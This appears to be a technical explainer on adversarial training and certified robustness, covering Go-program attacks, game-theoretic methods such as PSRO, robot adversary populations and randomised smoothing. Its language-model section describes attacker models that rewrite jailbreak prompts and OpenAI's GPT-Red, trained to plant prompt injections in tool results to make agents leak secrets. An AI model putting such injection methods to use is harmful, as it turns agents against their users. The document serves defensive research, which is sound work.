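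The first defence, which KataGo's developer added in December 2022, starts some practice games from attack positions. The share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent as other players found new cyclic positions. Further training raised the original attacker's win rate against this defence from 0% to 92%. This used 8% as much computing as training the defence did, and barely changed the attacker's strategy.

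A separate attacker exploited a different weakness by setting up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so the attacker's stones, which had looked dead, survive. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this "gift" attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng's team then trained another cyclic attacker that beat the updated program with a larger, longer ring.

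For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of the alternating loop. In each round they trained the defender until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the attacker until it won most games or used up its budget. With some search, each defender usually beat its latest attacker and all the earlier ones but rarely won every game, even though the attackers were weak players. The ninth attacker won 90% of games against the final defender after using 26% as much computing, and it still won 42% when the defender searched for 65,536 visits.

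Tseng's team then tested the final defender against a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They started from an early version of the original attacker, before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new attacker found a cyclic attack anyway and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing. Without any search of its own, it won 13%. At 4,096 visits, its win rate levelled off at 4%.

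The third defence replaced the convolutional network that most Go programs use. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the programs misjudge large rings. Tseng's team trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training took 563 GPU-days. The team estimated that the program reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it, and a version with further training won 78%.

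| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
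| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks alone are probably not the cause. Tseng's team suspect self-play, since a program that practises only against copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid the mistake.

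Training the defender made attacks require more computing and succeed less often, especially when the defender searched longer. Attackers still found a way to beat it each time, and a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand. The 26% and 5% figures may understate how much computing the attacks required, because the defender's total seems to include the computing used to learn Go. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them.

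### Recognising overfitting to one opponent

A defender has overfitted when it has learned to beat a particular opponent without fixing the weakness behind the attack. According to Liu's team, Gleave and colleagues had already found that retraining a robot against one adversary could make it weaker against others. Results against the training opponent can't reveal overfitting, so the best check is to train a new attacker from a different starting point. In the Go experiments, the final defender had beaten all eight attackers from the earlier rounds, and only newly trained attackers exposed the problem.

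It also helps to play every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. Tseng's team found that defenders mostly beat earlier attackers, while attackers mostly beat the defenders they had trained on and all the earlier ones. Both sides were getting better at beating earlier opponents, but the defender wasn't getting ahead. Three defenders seemed harder to beat until the ninth attacker defeated them too. The team concluded that those three had seemed stronger only because the attackers they faced had got stuck in training.

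Other signs can be seen without a new attacker. A large drop in ordinary performance, like the fall from 95% to 35% in Peng's StarCraft test, suggests the defender has specialised. A score that keeps swinging during training suggests the two sides are cycling through the same strategies. If a slight variation of an old attack succeeds, the defender has probably memorised examples. For instance, the rings that fooled KataGo differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside them, and people found them all about equally easy to handle.

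### What the Go researchers propose

Learning to resist a known attack takes fairly little compute, so Tseng's team think that a program trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, and the team suggest looking for methods that need less compute. One example is latent adversarial training, in which the opponent alters the network's internal activations and doesn't have to find real moves that produce the same effect. This could expose the defender to many more failures with the same compute, although some might never occur on a real board.

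Another suggestion is to let the defender keep learning after deployment, so that attackers no longer face a fixed policy. If the program's weights are public, an attacker could still prepare against a private copy and win the first few games before the defender adapted. Tseng's team also recommend game-theoretic training methods that maintain a population of opponents, in the hope that the program will discover strategies like the cyclic attack on its own.

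## Training against many opponents

A defender that trains only against its latest opponent can keep cycling through the same strategies, as it does in matching pennies. Developers can instead save every opponent that training produces and train the defender against a mixture of them. They then have to decide how to mix the opponents and how to make sure they differ from each other.

### Best responses and their averages

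Suppose two sides playing rock-paper-scissors take turns learning a best response to the other's latest move. The defender starts with rock, so the adversary learns paper, the defender learns scissors, and the adversary learns rock. The defender then learns paper, the adversary learns scissors, and the defender returns to rock.

The defender is harder to beat when it combines its three policies than when it uses only one. If it picks one at random for each game, it plays each move a third of the time. This is the equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can beat it on average.

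This simple average works because the three moves are equally valuable. If a win with rock counted double, the best responses wouldn't change, so training would still go through the three moves equally often. But a defender that mixed them equally would lose a third of a point per game on average to an opponent that always played rock. In equilibrium, each side would then play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

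Fictitious play finds these proportions by having each player respond to the average of everything the other has played so far. If both players start with rock, and switch whenever a new move becomes at least as good as their current one, they play:

1. Rock once.
2. Paper three times, scissors twice, rock twice.
3. Paper four times, scissors twice, rock twice, and so on in the same pattern.

The frequencies of the moves approach ¼, ½ and ¼. After $n$ games, a best response to those frequencies gains only $1/n$ of a point per game, or 0.01 after 100 games. Fictitious play converges in this sense in two-player zero-sum games generally. The moves keep changing, however, so a developer who uses this method has to deploy the average policy rather than the last one.

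### A double-oracle run by hand

Fictitious play can take many rounds because each round changes the average only a little. The double-oracle method computes the mixture directly by solving a small game in which each side may use only a short list of strategies. It then searches all possible strategies for each side's best response to that solution, adds those responses to the lists, and solves the game again. When neither side has a new strategy that does better, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game.

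Take the earlier game between a guard and an attacker, but with five targets worth 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose both lists start with target 3:

| Round | Guard's list | Attacker's list | Solution of the small game | Guard's loss | Strategy to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Guard 3, attack 3 | 0 | Attack 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 3 | Guard 3, attack 1 | 6 | Guard 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | Guard 1 with probability 6/7; attack 1 with probability 1/7 | 0.86 | Attack 2 |
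| 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Guard 1, attack 2 | 4 | Guard 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Guard 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with 0.4; attack 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with 0.6 | 2.4 | None |

In round 5, attacking target 1 gains $6\times0.4=2.4$ on average and attacking target 2 gains $4\times0.6=2.4$. Any other target gains at most 1, so the attacker has no better target to add, and the guard can't do better by moving to another target. The method didn't need to list targets 4 and 5, and a thousand more targets worth 1 would not have added a round.

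Until the search stops, the loss in the small game can greatly understate what the guard would lose to an unrestricted attacker. In round 3 the guard appears to lose only 0.86, but it loses 4 to an attacker who can choose any target. A defender may look safe only because it has been tested against few opponents.

Double oracle sometimes has to list every strategy in a game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this happens in rock-paper-scissors, because the equilibrium uses all three moves. They also cite evidence that equilibria in many games use relatively few strategies, depending on how long the game lasts and how much hidden information is revealed.

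### Policy-space response oracles

In Go or a robot contest, nobody can list all the strategies or compute an exact best response. Lanctot and colleagues replaced both steps with learning, in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start each player with one policy that acts at random.
2. Play the saved policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a probability for each saved policy.
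4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Save the new policies and go back to step 2.

Several older methods are special cases, which differ only in the probabilities chosen in step 3:

| Probability of each saved opponent | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
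| Equal for all | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues see drawbacks in both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play ignores the payoffs when it chooses the probabilities, so it can only adjust the mixture by producing the same responses repeatedly. Double oracle trains only against opponents that the current equilibrium uses. The guard's attacker never strikes target 3 in equilibrium, so a neural network trained against that attacker might never learn how to respond to a strike there. Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every saved policy at least a small probability.

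The payoff table makes PSRO computationally demanding. With 50 policies on each side there are 2,500 pairings, and adding one more policy per side creates another 101. Lanctot and colleagues' faster version fixes the number of policies in advance, trains them all in parallel and doesn't use the table, but it loses some accuracy. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the simulated games, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes another variant.

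Learning also makes the stopping rule less reliable. In the guard example, anyone could confirm that no better response existed by checking the five targets. With neural networks, we know only that the latest training run failed to find one.

### Adversary populations for robots

Robots that face unexpected forces can benefit from several opponents too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. The usual kind of random adversary doesn't help much, because it adds noise around one preferred force. The robot can lean against that force or, if the noise is large, rely on the gusts cancelling out, so it never learns that a strong,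 steady wind could come from either side.

The remedy is to train several adversaries at once. At the start of each practice run, the program picks one at random, and that adversary adds its forces to the robot's actions until the run ends. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. PPO then updates the robot and whichever adversaries took part. If the robot starts leaning against one adversary, another can gain by pushing from the opposite side. The adversaries aren't explicitly rewarded for differing from each other, so the method relies on random starting weights and training noise to make them differ.

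The population's size limits the mixtures it can represent. In the guard example, the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 0.4 and target 2 with probability 0.6 in equilibrium. Five attackers who each stick to one target can reproduce this if two choose target 1 and three choose target 2, but two such attackers can't. But each adversary in a larger population gets less training, so Vinitsky and colleagues expected diminishing returns from adding more.

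They tested the method on three simulated robots, Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, with ten training runs each and eight held-out combinations of mass and friction. They report that training against a single adversary didn't consistently make the robot more robust, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policy. Policies trained against a population of adversaries resisted new adversaries and coped better with changes in mass and friction. They did about as well as policies trained with randomly varied mass and friction. This is a demanding comparison because those policies had trained on the same ranges used to tune the methods.

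Choosing the training settings is harder with an adversary, because a high score may mean that the robot is good or that its adversary is weak. Vinitsky's team therefore chose settings by how well the robot performed with a separate set of masses and frictions.

### Adversaries of unknown type

A training population usually contains only opponents that try to do as much damage as possible. A faulty robot, or a saboteur trying to avoid detection, behaves differently. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, study a team in which one member may have been taken over, and the others know neither which member it is nor what its aim is. They model this as a Bayesian game in which the adversary's aim is its type, and the rest of the team form a belief about that type from what they observe.

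There are infinitely many possible aims, so Kazari and Dán group adversaries by how much harm they do to an ordinary, undefended team. If that team averages $V_{\max}$ without an adversary, $V_{\min}$ with the worst one and $V$ with the adversary in question, the severity is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

If the team normally scores 100 and the worst adversary reduces this to 20, an adversary that reduces it to 60 has a severity of ½. Kazari and Dán divide the severity scale into $K$ equal bands and train one adversary for each. Each adversary does as much damage as it can to the team being trained, but the harm it would do to the undefended team must stay within its band. Kazari and Dán prove that two policies that do very different amounts of harm to the same team must also act differently, so the bands force the adversaries to differ.

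BATPAL trains the team against all the bands at once. A recurrent network uses observations from each game to estimate which member is compromised and how severe the attack is, and the team's policy takes that estimate as an input. The aim is to minimise Bayesian regret, the average shortfall compared with a team that knew the adversary's policy and had prepared for it.

The paper also bounds the regret for an adversary in band $k$ by

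$$\frac{k}{K}(V_{\max}-V_{\min}).$$

With four bands and the scores above, the bound is 20 points for the mildest band and 80 for the most severe. But it applies only to a team that trained for that one band and sees the full state. BATPAL trains one team for all the bands, and its members see only part of the state, so the evidence for BATPAL comes from experiments.

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with other defences in four simulated environments, using ten attackers in each. In one StarCraft battle with five units per side, the teams' win rates were:

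| | BATPAL | Vinitsky's population | Two-speed training | No defence | Trained for the known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 94% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Mildest band | 66% | 79% | 84% | 58% | 96% |
| Most severe band | 70% | 8% | 5% | 0% | 73% |
| Attacker trained against Vinitsky's method | 51% | 58% | 1% | 0% | 64% |
| New attacker, aiming for maximum damage | 72% | 20% | 22% | 0% | 75% |
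| New attacker, partly avoiding detection | 52% | 21% | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| New attacker, mostly avoiding detection | 71% | 74% | 57% | 38% | 90% |

(Two-speed training is the method from *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, in which the attacker learns faster than the defender.)

None of the defences had trained on the three new attackers. BATPAL did better against them than every other defence in 11 of 12 cases across the four environments, excluding the team that knew its attacker. In only 7 of 12 cases do Kazari and Dán's results show BATPAL beating a rival defence against the attack that the rival trained on, although they write that it almost always does.

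Against each of the ten attackers, Vinitsky's method did better than no defence in a StarCraft battle with ten units, but worse than no defence in a three-agent navigation task. Training against a population therefore doesn't guarantee robustness outside the robot tasks for which Vinitsky's team designed it.

The variety of the adversaries doesn't fully explain BATPAL's results. When Kazari and Dán replaced its adversaries with four fixed ones chosen to differ from each other, the win rate against the attacker that partly avoided detection fell from 52% to 14% in the five-unit battle. Removing the belief network instead lowered it to 30%. Giving the team the adversary's true band during training also lowered it, to 42%, perhaps because the band measures how harmful an attack is but not how it works.

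All ten attackers were fixed policies, and some had trained against other defences. An attacker trained from scratch against the finished BATPAL team would be a harder test.

### Switching among saved policies

A defence against the worst adversary is often too cautious when the actual adversary is weak or absent. The defender could instead keep several policies and learn during deployment which one to use. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, do this for robots whose observations an attacker can alter. (The first author also led the work on two-speed training.)

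The defender measures its success by regret. Over $T$ games, this is how much more it would have earned with the single best policy, given the attacks that actually took place:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi,\pi_a^t)-V(\pi_d^t,\pi_a^t)\big].$$

Here $\pi_d^t$ and $\pi_a^t$ are the defender's and attacker's policies in game $t$. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per game goes to zero.

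Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee this when the comparison covers every possible policy, even if the attacker can make each state look like only one other. So they restrict the comparison to a set of $K$ saved policies. The defender draws one at the start of each game, observes its total reward and raises the probability of policies that have done well. This is EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards an opponent may control. In games of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the average regret is at most

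$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 games, this is 20% of the largest possible reward, and it halves each time the number of games quadruples.

The guarantee is useful only if the saved policies are good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore look for policies that no mixture of the others can replace. Suppose three policies earn:

| | No attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
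| Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate | 7 | 3 |

A defender that chooses "fast" or "careful" by coin toss averages 8 without an attack and 4 with one. This beats "moderate" in both cases, so "moderate" is dominated and the defender can drop it. To build the set of policies, the training program repeatedly searches for a new policy and an attack under which that policy beats every saved policy by the largest margin.

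The paper proves that a finite set of policies is always enough to come as close to the best possible response as the developer likes, but the set may have to be enormous. In one $H$-step game with only two states and two actions, any set with fewer than $2^H$ policies falls short by at least ¼ against some attack. With 20 steps, avoiding that shortfall takes more than a million policies.

In practice, five were enough to improve on earlier methods for four simulated robots. The table gives average rewards without an attack, followed by those under PA-AD, the strongest attack that the team used:

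| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| WocaR, trained on an estimate of the worst case | 3,616 / 2,579 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| Five policies with switching | 3,652 / 2,896 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The gains under attack are large for Walker2d and Ant, but those for Hopper and HalfCheetah are smaller than the standard deviation of the results. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods.

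The first row also updates the earlier results for ATLA, because PA-AD did far more damage on Ant than any of the six attacks in ATLA's original evaluation.

The attackers in this table knew the five policies and expected the defender to find the best one. They then kept to a single attack, and the defender could take up to 800 games to adapt. Liu and colleagues also tried attackers that switched on and off, and again the adaptive defender earned more on average than the fixed ones. But a defender that needs hundreds of games to adapt offers little protection if one successful attack can cause serious damage.

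### Adversaries that react to the defender's choices

Regret in this form has a weakness when the adversary reacts. It takes the attacks as given and ignores how a different policy would have changed them. Suppose a patrol drone can fly fast or slowly, and an adversary attacks whenever the drone flew fast on its previous flight:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 10 |
| Slow | 1 | 9 |

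A drone that always flies fast soon earns 2 per flight. Its regret is zero, because flying slowly would have earned only 1 under the same attacks. But if it always flew slowly, the attacks would stop and it would earn 9.

Policy regret corrects this by comparing the defender with the best fixed policy *and the adversary's response to that policy*:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi,R(\pi))-V(\pi_d^t,\pi_a^t)\big],$$

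where $R(\pi)$ is how the adversary acts once the defender has used $\pi$ for a while. The fast drone's policy regret is about 7 per flight.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) shows how a defender can keep policy regret low even when neither side sees the full state. The defender maintains a set of models of the world and the adversary that fit its data. It picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable of these models, then uses that policy for a long stretch of games. It ignores the first few games of each stretch, while the adversary is still reacting to the previous policy, and ends the stretch early if the data contradict the chosen model.

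The policy regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of games, so the average shortfall per game shrinks about tenfold when the number of games rises a hundredfold. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even in a two-step game with an adversary that never reacts.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The adversary may respond only to the defender's last $m$ policies, or must at least give older ones rapidly shrinking weight. Its response must change smoothly with the defender's policy, and the rule behind the response must stay the same, which fails if an attacker discovers a new exploit halfway through. The defender's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state within a window of $\kappa$ steps. For games small enough to write out as tables, the bound on the game's complexity grows exponentially with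 $\kappa$. If each side has ten possible observations and the window is three steps long, this contributes a factor of a million to the bound.

Arora's results are theorems about an idealised learner. Liu and colleagues tested a working system, but its guarantee does not account for how the adversary would have reacted to a different policy. Neither gives a deployed defender a guarantee against an attacker that is still learning.

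### Language-model training as a game

Developers usually train language models against jailbreaks by collecting harmful prompts and rewarding the model for handling them safely. A fixed collection goes out of date as attackers find new methods, so several teams now train an attacking model alongside the model it attacks.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, AdvGame. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards something safe. The attacker earns its reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

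The game is non-zero-sum. In a zero-sum version, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would be too easy and would teach the defender little. The attacker and defender learn at the same time, and a third model judges pairs of attempts because language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one.

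*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the attacker and defender in turn. It keeps the safety part of the game zero-sum and penalizes the defender for refusing harmless requests, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. An ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so *MAGIC* first trains the attacker on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request.

Both teams give the attacker and defender separate networks. They criticise an earlier method, Self-RedTeam, for training one network to play both roles, because the two roles pull its weights in opposite directions.

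These games differ from rock-paper-scissors because the defender sees the attacker's move before it answers, so in principle it could learn the best reply to every prompt and would have no reason to randomise. Wen and colleagues use this to prove that if every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, a defender in equilibrium always replies safely, because a defender that gave an unsafe reply could do better by switching to the safe one. But the proof assumes that the defender has found the best reply to every possible prompt. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so the theorem describes the goal of training, and its guarantee may not hold for the trained model.

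Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each model is a table with a separate entry for every input and is penalized for moving too far from its starting point. The argument seems to have a gap, because it lets the defender's best answer depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the same wording, the best answer depends on how often the attacker produces that wording from each, so the defender has to estimate how likely it is that the sender's intentions are harmful.

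Both teams report that their defenders resist more attacks without becoming less useful. The models are fairly small (AdvGame's have 7 and 8 billion parameters).

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searches for prompt injections. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

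GPT-Red can change one tool result, such as a web page or an email, or a small set of unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it will alter. It can also send the defender a limited number of trial attacks, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probabilities of the words the defender produced. Most outside attackers learn less than this from a failed attempt, although GPT-Red never sees the defender's weights.

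Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
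5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, led it to search for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others. Training the attacker against a frozen defender made it more likely to repeat one kind of attack, and it did worse against defenders it hadn't trained against.

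Wallace and colleagues also compared three attackers as training partners for a smaller defender model. The first was a frozen language model instructed to attack, the second was the same kind of model but could test its attacks on the defender, and the third learned alongside the defender. The defender trained with the third attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to its models since GPT-5.2. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 gave these results:

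| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks the model in held-out scenarios from a 2025 competition | Attack success below 4%, averaged over attempts |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and types of task | Model resists more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
| Human-written attacks from the same competition | Model resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Model resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

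The figure of under 4% comes from a test in which GPT-Red was the attacker, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it may have seen similar methods of attack in training. An attacker trained separately could well succeed more often. The human-written attacks were static, since the competitors had written them for other models. However, OpenAI ran the GPT-Red test without the extra safeguards used in its deployed products, which probably made the attacks succeed more often than they would in deployment.

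### Equilibrium or a stronger opponent

The guard's solution was an equilibrium because neither side could gain by changing its strategy. GPT-5.6 hasn't reached an equilibrium by that standard, because an attacker could gain by choosing attacks that the model hadn't trained on. Its held-out tests included strong attacks that GPT-Red had already found, and nearly half the attempts in the hardest set may have succeeded. Grading errors and ambiguous cases can explain some of these apparent successes, but probably not most of them.

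The training doesn't seem to have cycled either. Wallace and colleagues tested successive versions of the attacker against successive versions of the defender, and later attackers did better against almost all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a new best response would have lost to some of the old policies. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily. This is good evidence that both sides improved, but the Go attackers showed a similar pattern, and a newly trained attacker still beat the final Go defender.

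Even a true equilibrium of the training game would protect the defender only against attacks the game allows. GPT-Red changes one tool result or a few files at a time, while a real attacker might control several web pages that the same agent reads. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red less on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, and plans to extend its training in all three.

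## Proving a minimum reward by adding noise

A defender may face a stronger opponent than any it trained against. For some limited classes of attack, researchers can prove a lower bound, called a certificate, on the defender's performance against every adversary in the class. One of the most general methods adds random noise to what the defender observes. The proof relies on the known distribution of the noise, so it works for networks too large to analyse directly.

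### Randomised smoothing for a classifier

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard definition of randomised smoothing, the method of voting over noisy copies of an input. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\Pr\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian, with an independent draw from a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each number in the input. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if one label is likely enough under the noise, no change to $x$ below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter $g(x)$. They measured a change by its $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

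Let $p$ be the probability of the most common label, and $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$. If $p$ is above ½, the certified radius is at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the bound is $0.2\times1.645\approx0.33$.

To see why, suppose an adversary moves $x$ a distance $B$. The cloud of noisy copies around $x$ moves with it. Before the move, $f$ gave some other label to a share $1-p$ of the cloud. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, shows where those other labels would do the most harm: beyond a flat boundary that the cloud is moving straight towards. This boundary starts at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the cloud, and the move brings it closer by $B$. The probability of the original label is therefore still at least

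$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above ½ as long as $B$ is smaller than the certified radius.

### Why a policy is harder to certify

A policy acts many times, and its actions can reveal the noise. Suppose a policy is balancing a pole on a cart. The pole leans left, but the noise makes it appear to lean right, so the policy pushes the wrong way. An adversary that sees the push can work out the direction of the noise and use it to choose its next change.

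Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the proof used for classifiers fails when the adversary can adapt to earlier noise. That proof compares two distributions with the same shape but different centers. If the adversary's second change depends on the first noise draw, the distribution of noisy observations over the whole episode no longer keeps its shape.

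Earlier methods certified each step separately. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews one of them, CARRL. It calculates the lowest value the network could give each action if the true state were near the observed one, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Another approach proves that the action can't change at any step, but if the proof fails at even one step, the resulting bound on total reward can become useless. In Pong, a wrong movement matters far more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is moving away. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the total reward and allow individual actions to change.

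### Policy smoothing

At step $t$ the adversary adds $\epsilon_t$ to the observation $o_t$. The defender then adds its own noise $\delta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ and acts on $o_t+\epsilon_t+\delta_t$. The adversary has one budget for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\le B.$$

With $B=0.2$, the adversary could change each of 100 observations by 0.02, or change only one observation by 0.2. It may know the policy, the true state and everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise draws. But it has to choose its perturbation $\epsilon_t$ before it sees the current noise $\delta_t$.

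Take any yes-or-no outcome, such as winning the game or earning at least 100 points. If its probability without an adversary is at least $p$, Kumar and colleagues prove that its probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

This is the same formula as for a classifier, but $B$ now covers the whole episode. They prove it with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma:

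1. Replace an adversary that acts at random with a deterministic one, which can do at least as much damage to a fixed policy.
2. Let the adversary spend its whole budget, since this can only lower the worst-case bound.
3. Starting from the end of the episode, merge the last two changes into one at the earlier step. The noise is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the combined length of the changes.
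4. Repeat until the whole budget falls on the first number in the first observation. This leaves two bell curves a distance $B$ apart, which give the formula.

Changing the first observation isn't necessarily the best attack on a real policy, because the proof covers every possible game and policy with the same $p$. The worst case is a one-step game in which the policy succeeds whenever the first noisy number is below a threshold. That game reaches the bound exactly, so a better guarantee would need extra information about the game or the policy.

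For $p=0.95$ and $B=\sigma=0.2$, the bound is $\Phi(1.645-1)=\Phi(0.645)\approx0.74$. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time under its own noise will therefore succeed at least 74% of the time under any attack within the budget. Other budgets give:

| Budget $B$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed probability of success | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

More noise reduces $B/\sigma$, but it usually makes the policy worse at its task. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4 improves the guarantee at $B=0.2$ only if the policy still succeeds more than 87% of the time without an attack.

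The guarantee also depends on hiding the current noise draw from the adversary. Suppose a policy succeeds when a single noisy number lands within $1.96\sigma$ of its true value, which happens 95% of the time. An adversary with $B=\sigma$ that chooses its shift before the noise is drawn can reduce this to 83%. If it saw the noise first, it could always push the number further from the true value and reduce the success rate to 66%, which is below the guaranteed 74%.

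### From test episodes to a certificate

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the defender has to estimate it:

1. Train the policy with Gaussian noise added to its observations.
2. Freeze the policy and run many episodes with the same level of noise and no adversary. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the probability of success. For example, 9,550 wins in 10,000 episodes are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.95.
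4. Put that bound into the formula, and report the result with the noise level, the budget and the confidence level.

The 95% confidence refers to the estimate of $p$. If the estimate is right, the bound holds for every adversary within the budget. But the episodes usually come from a simulator, so the certificate applies to a real robot only if the robot succeeds at least as often under the same noise.

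In a scored game, the defender can apply the formula to the probability of reaching each score and add up the results. Suppose a policy scores at least one point 95% of the time and at least two points 80% of the time, for an average of 1.75. With $B=\sigma$, an attack can lower those probabilities to no less than 0.74 and 0.44, so the average score stays at least 1.18.

Smoothing a policy adds almost no computation at deployment, because the policy draws noise once per step instead of taking a vote over many draws. But the guarantee covers a single episode, and an attacker who can start many episodes gets another chance with each one because the noise is redrawn.

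### Results on control tasks and Atari games

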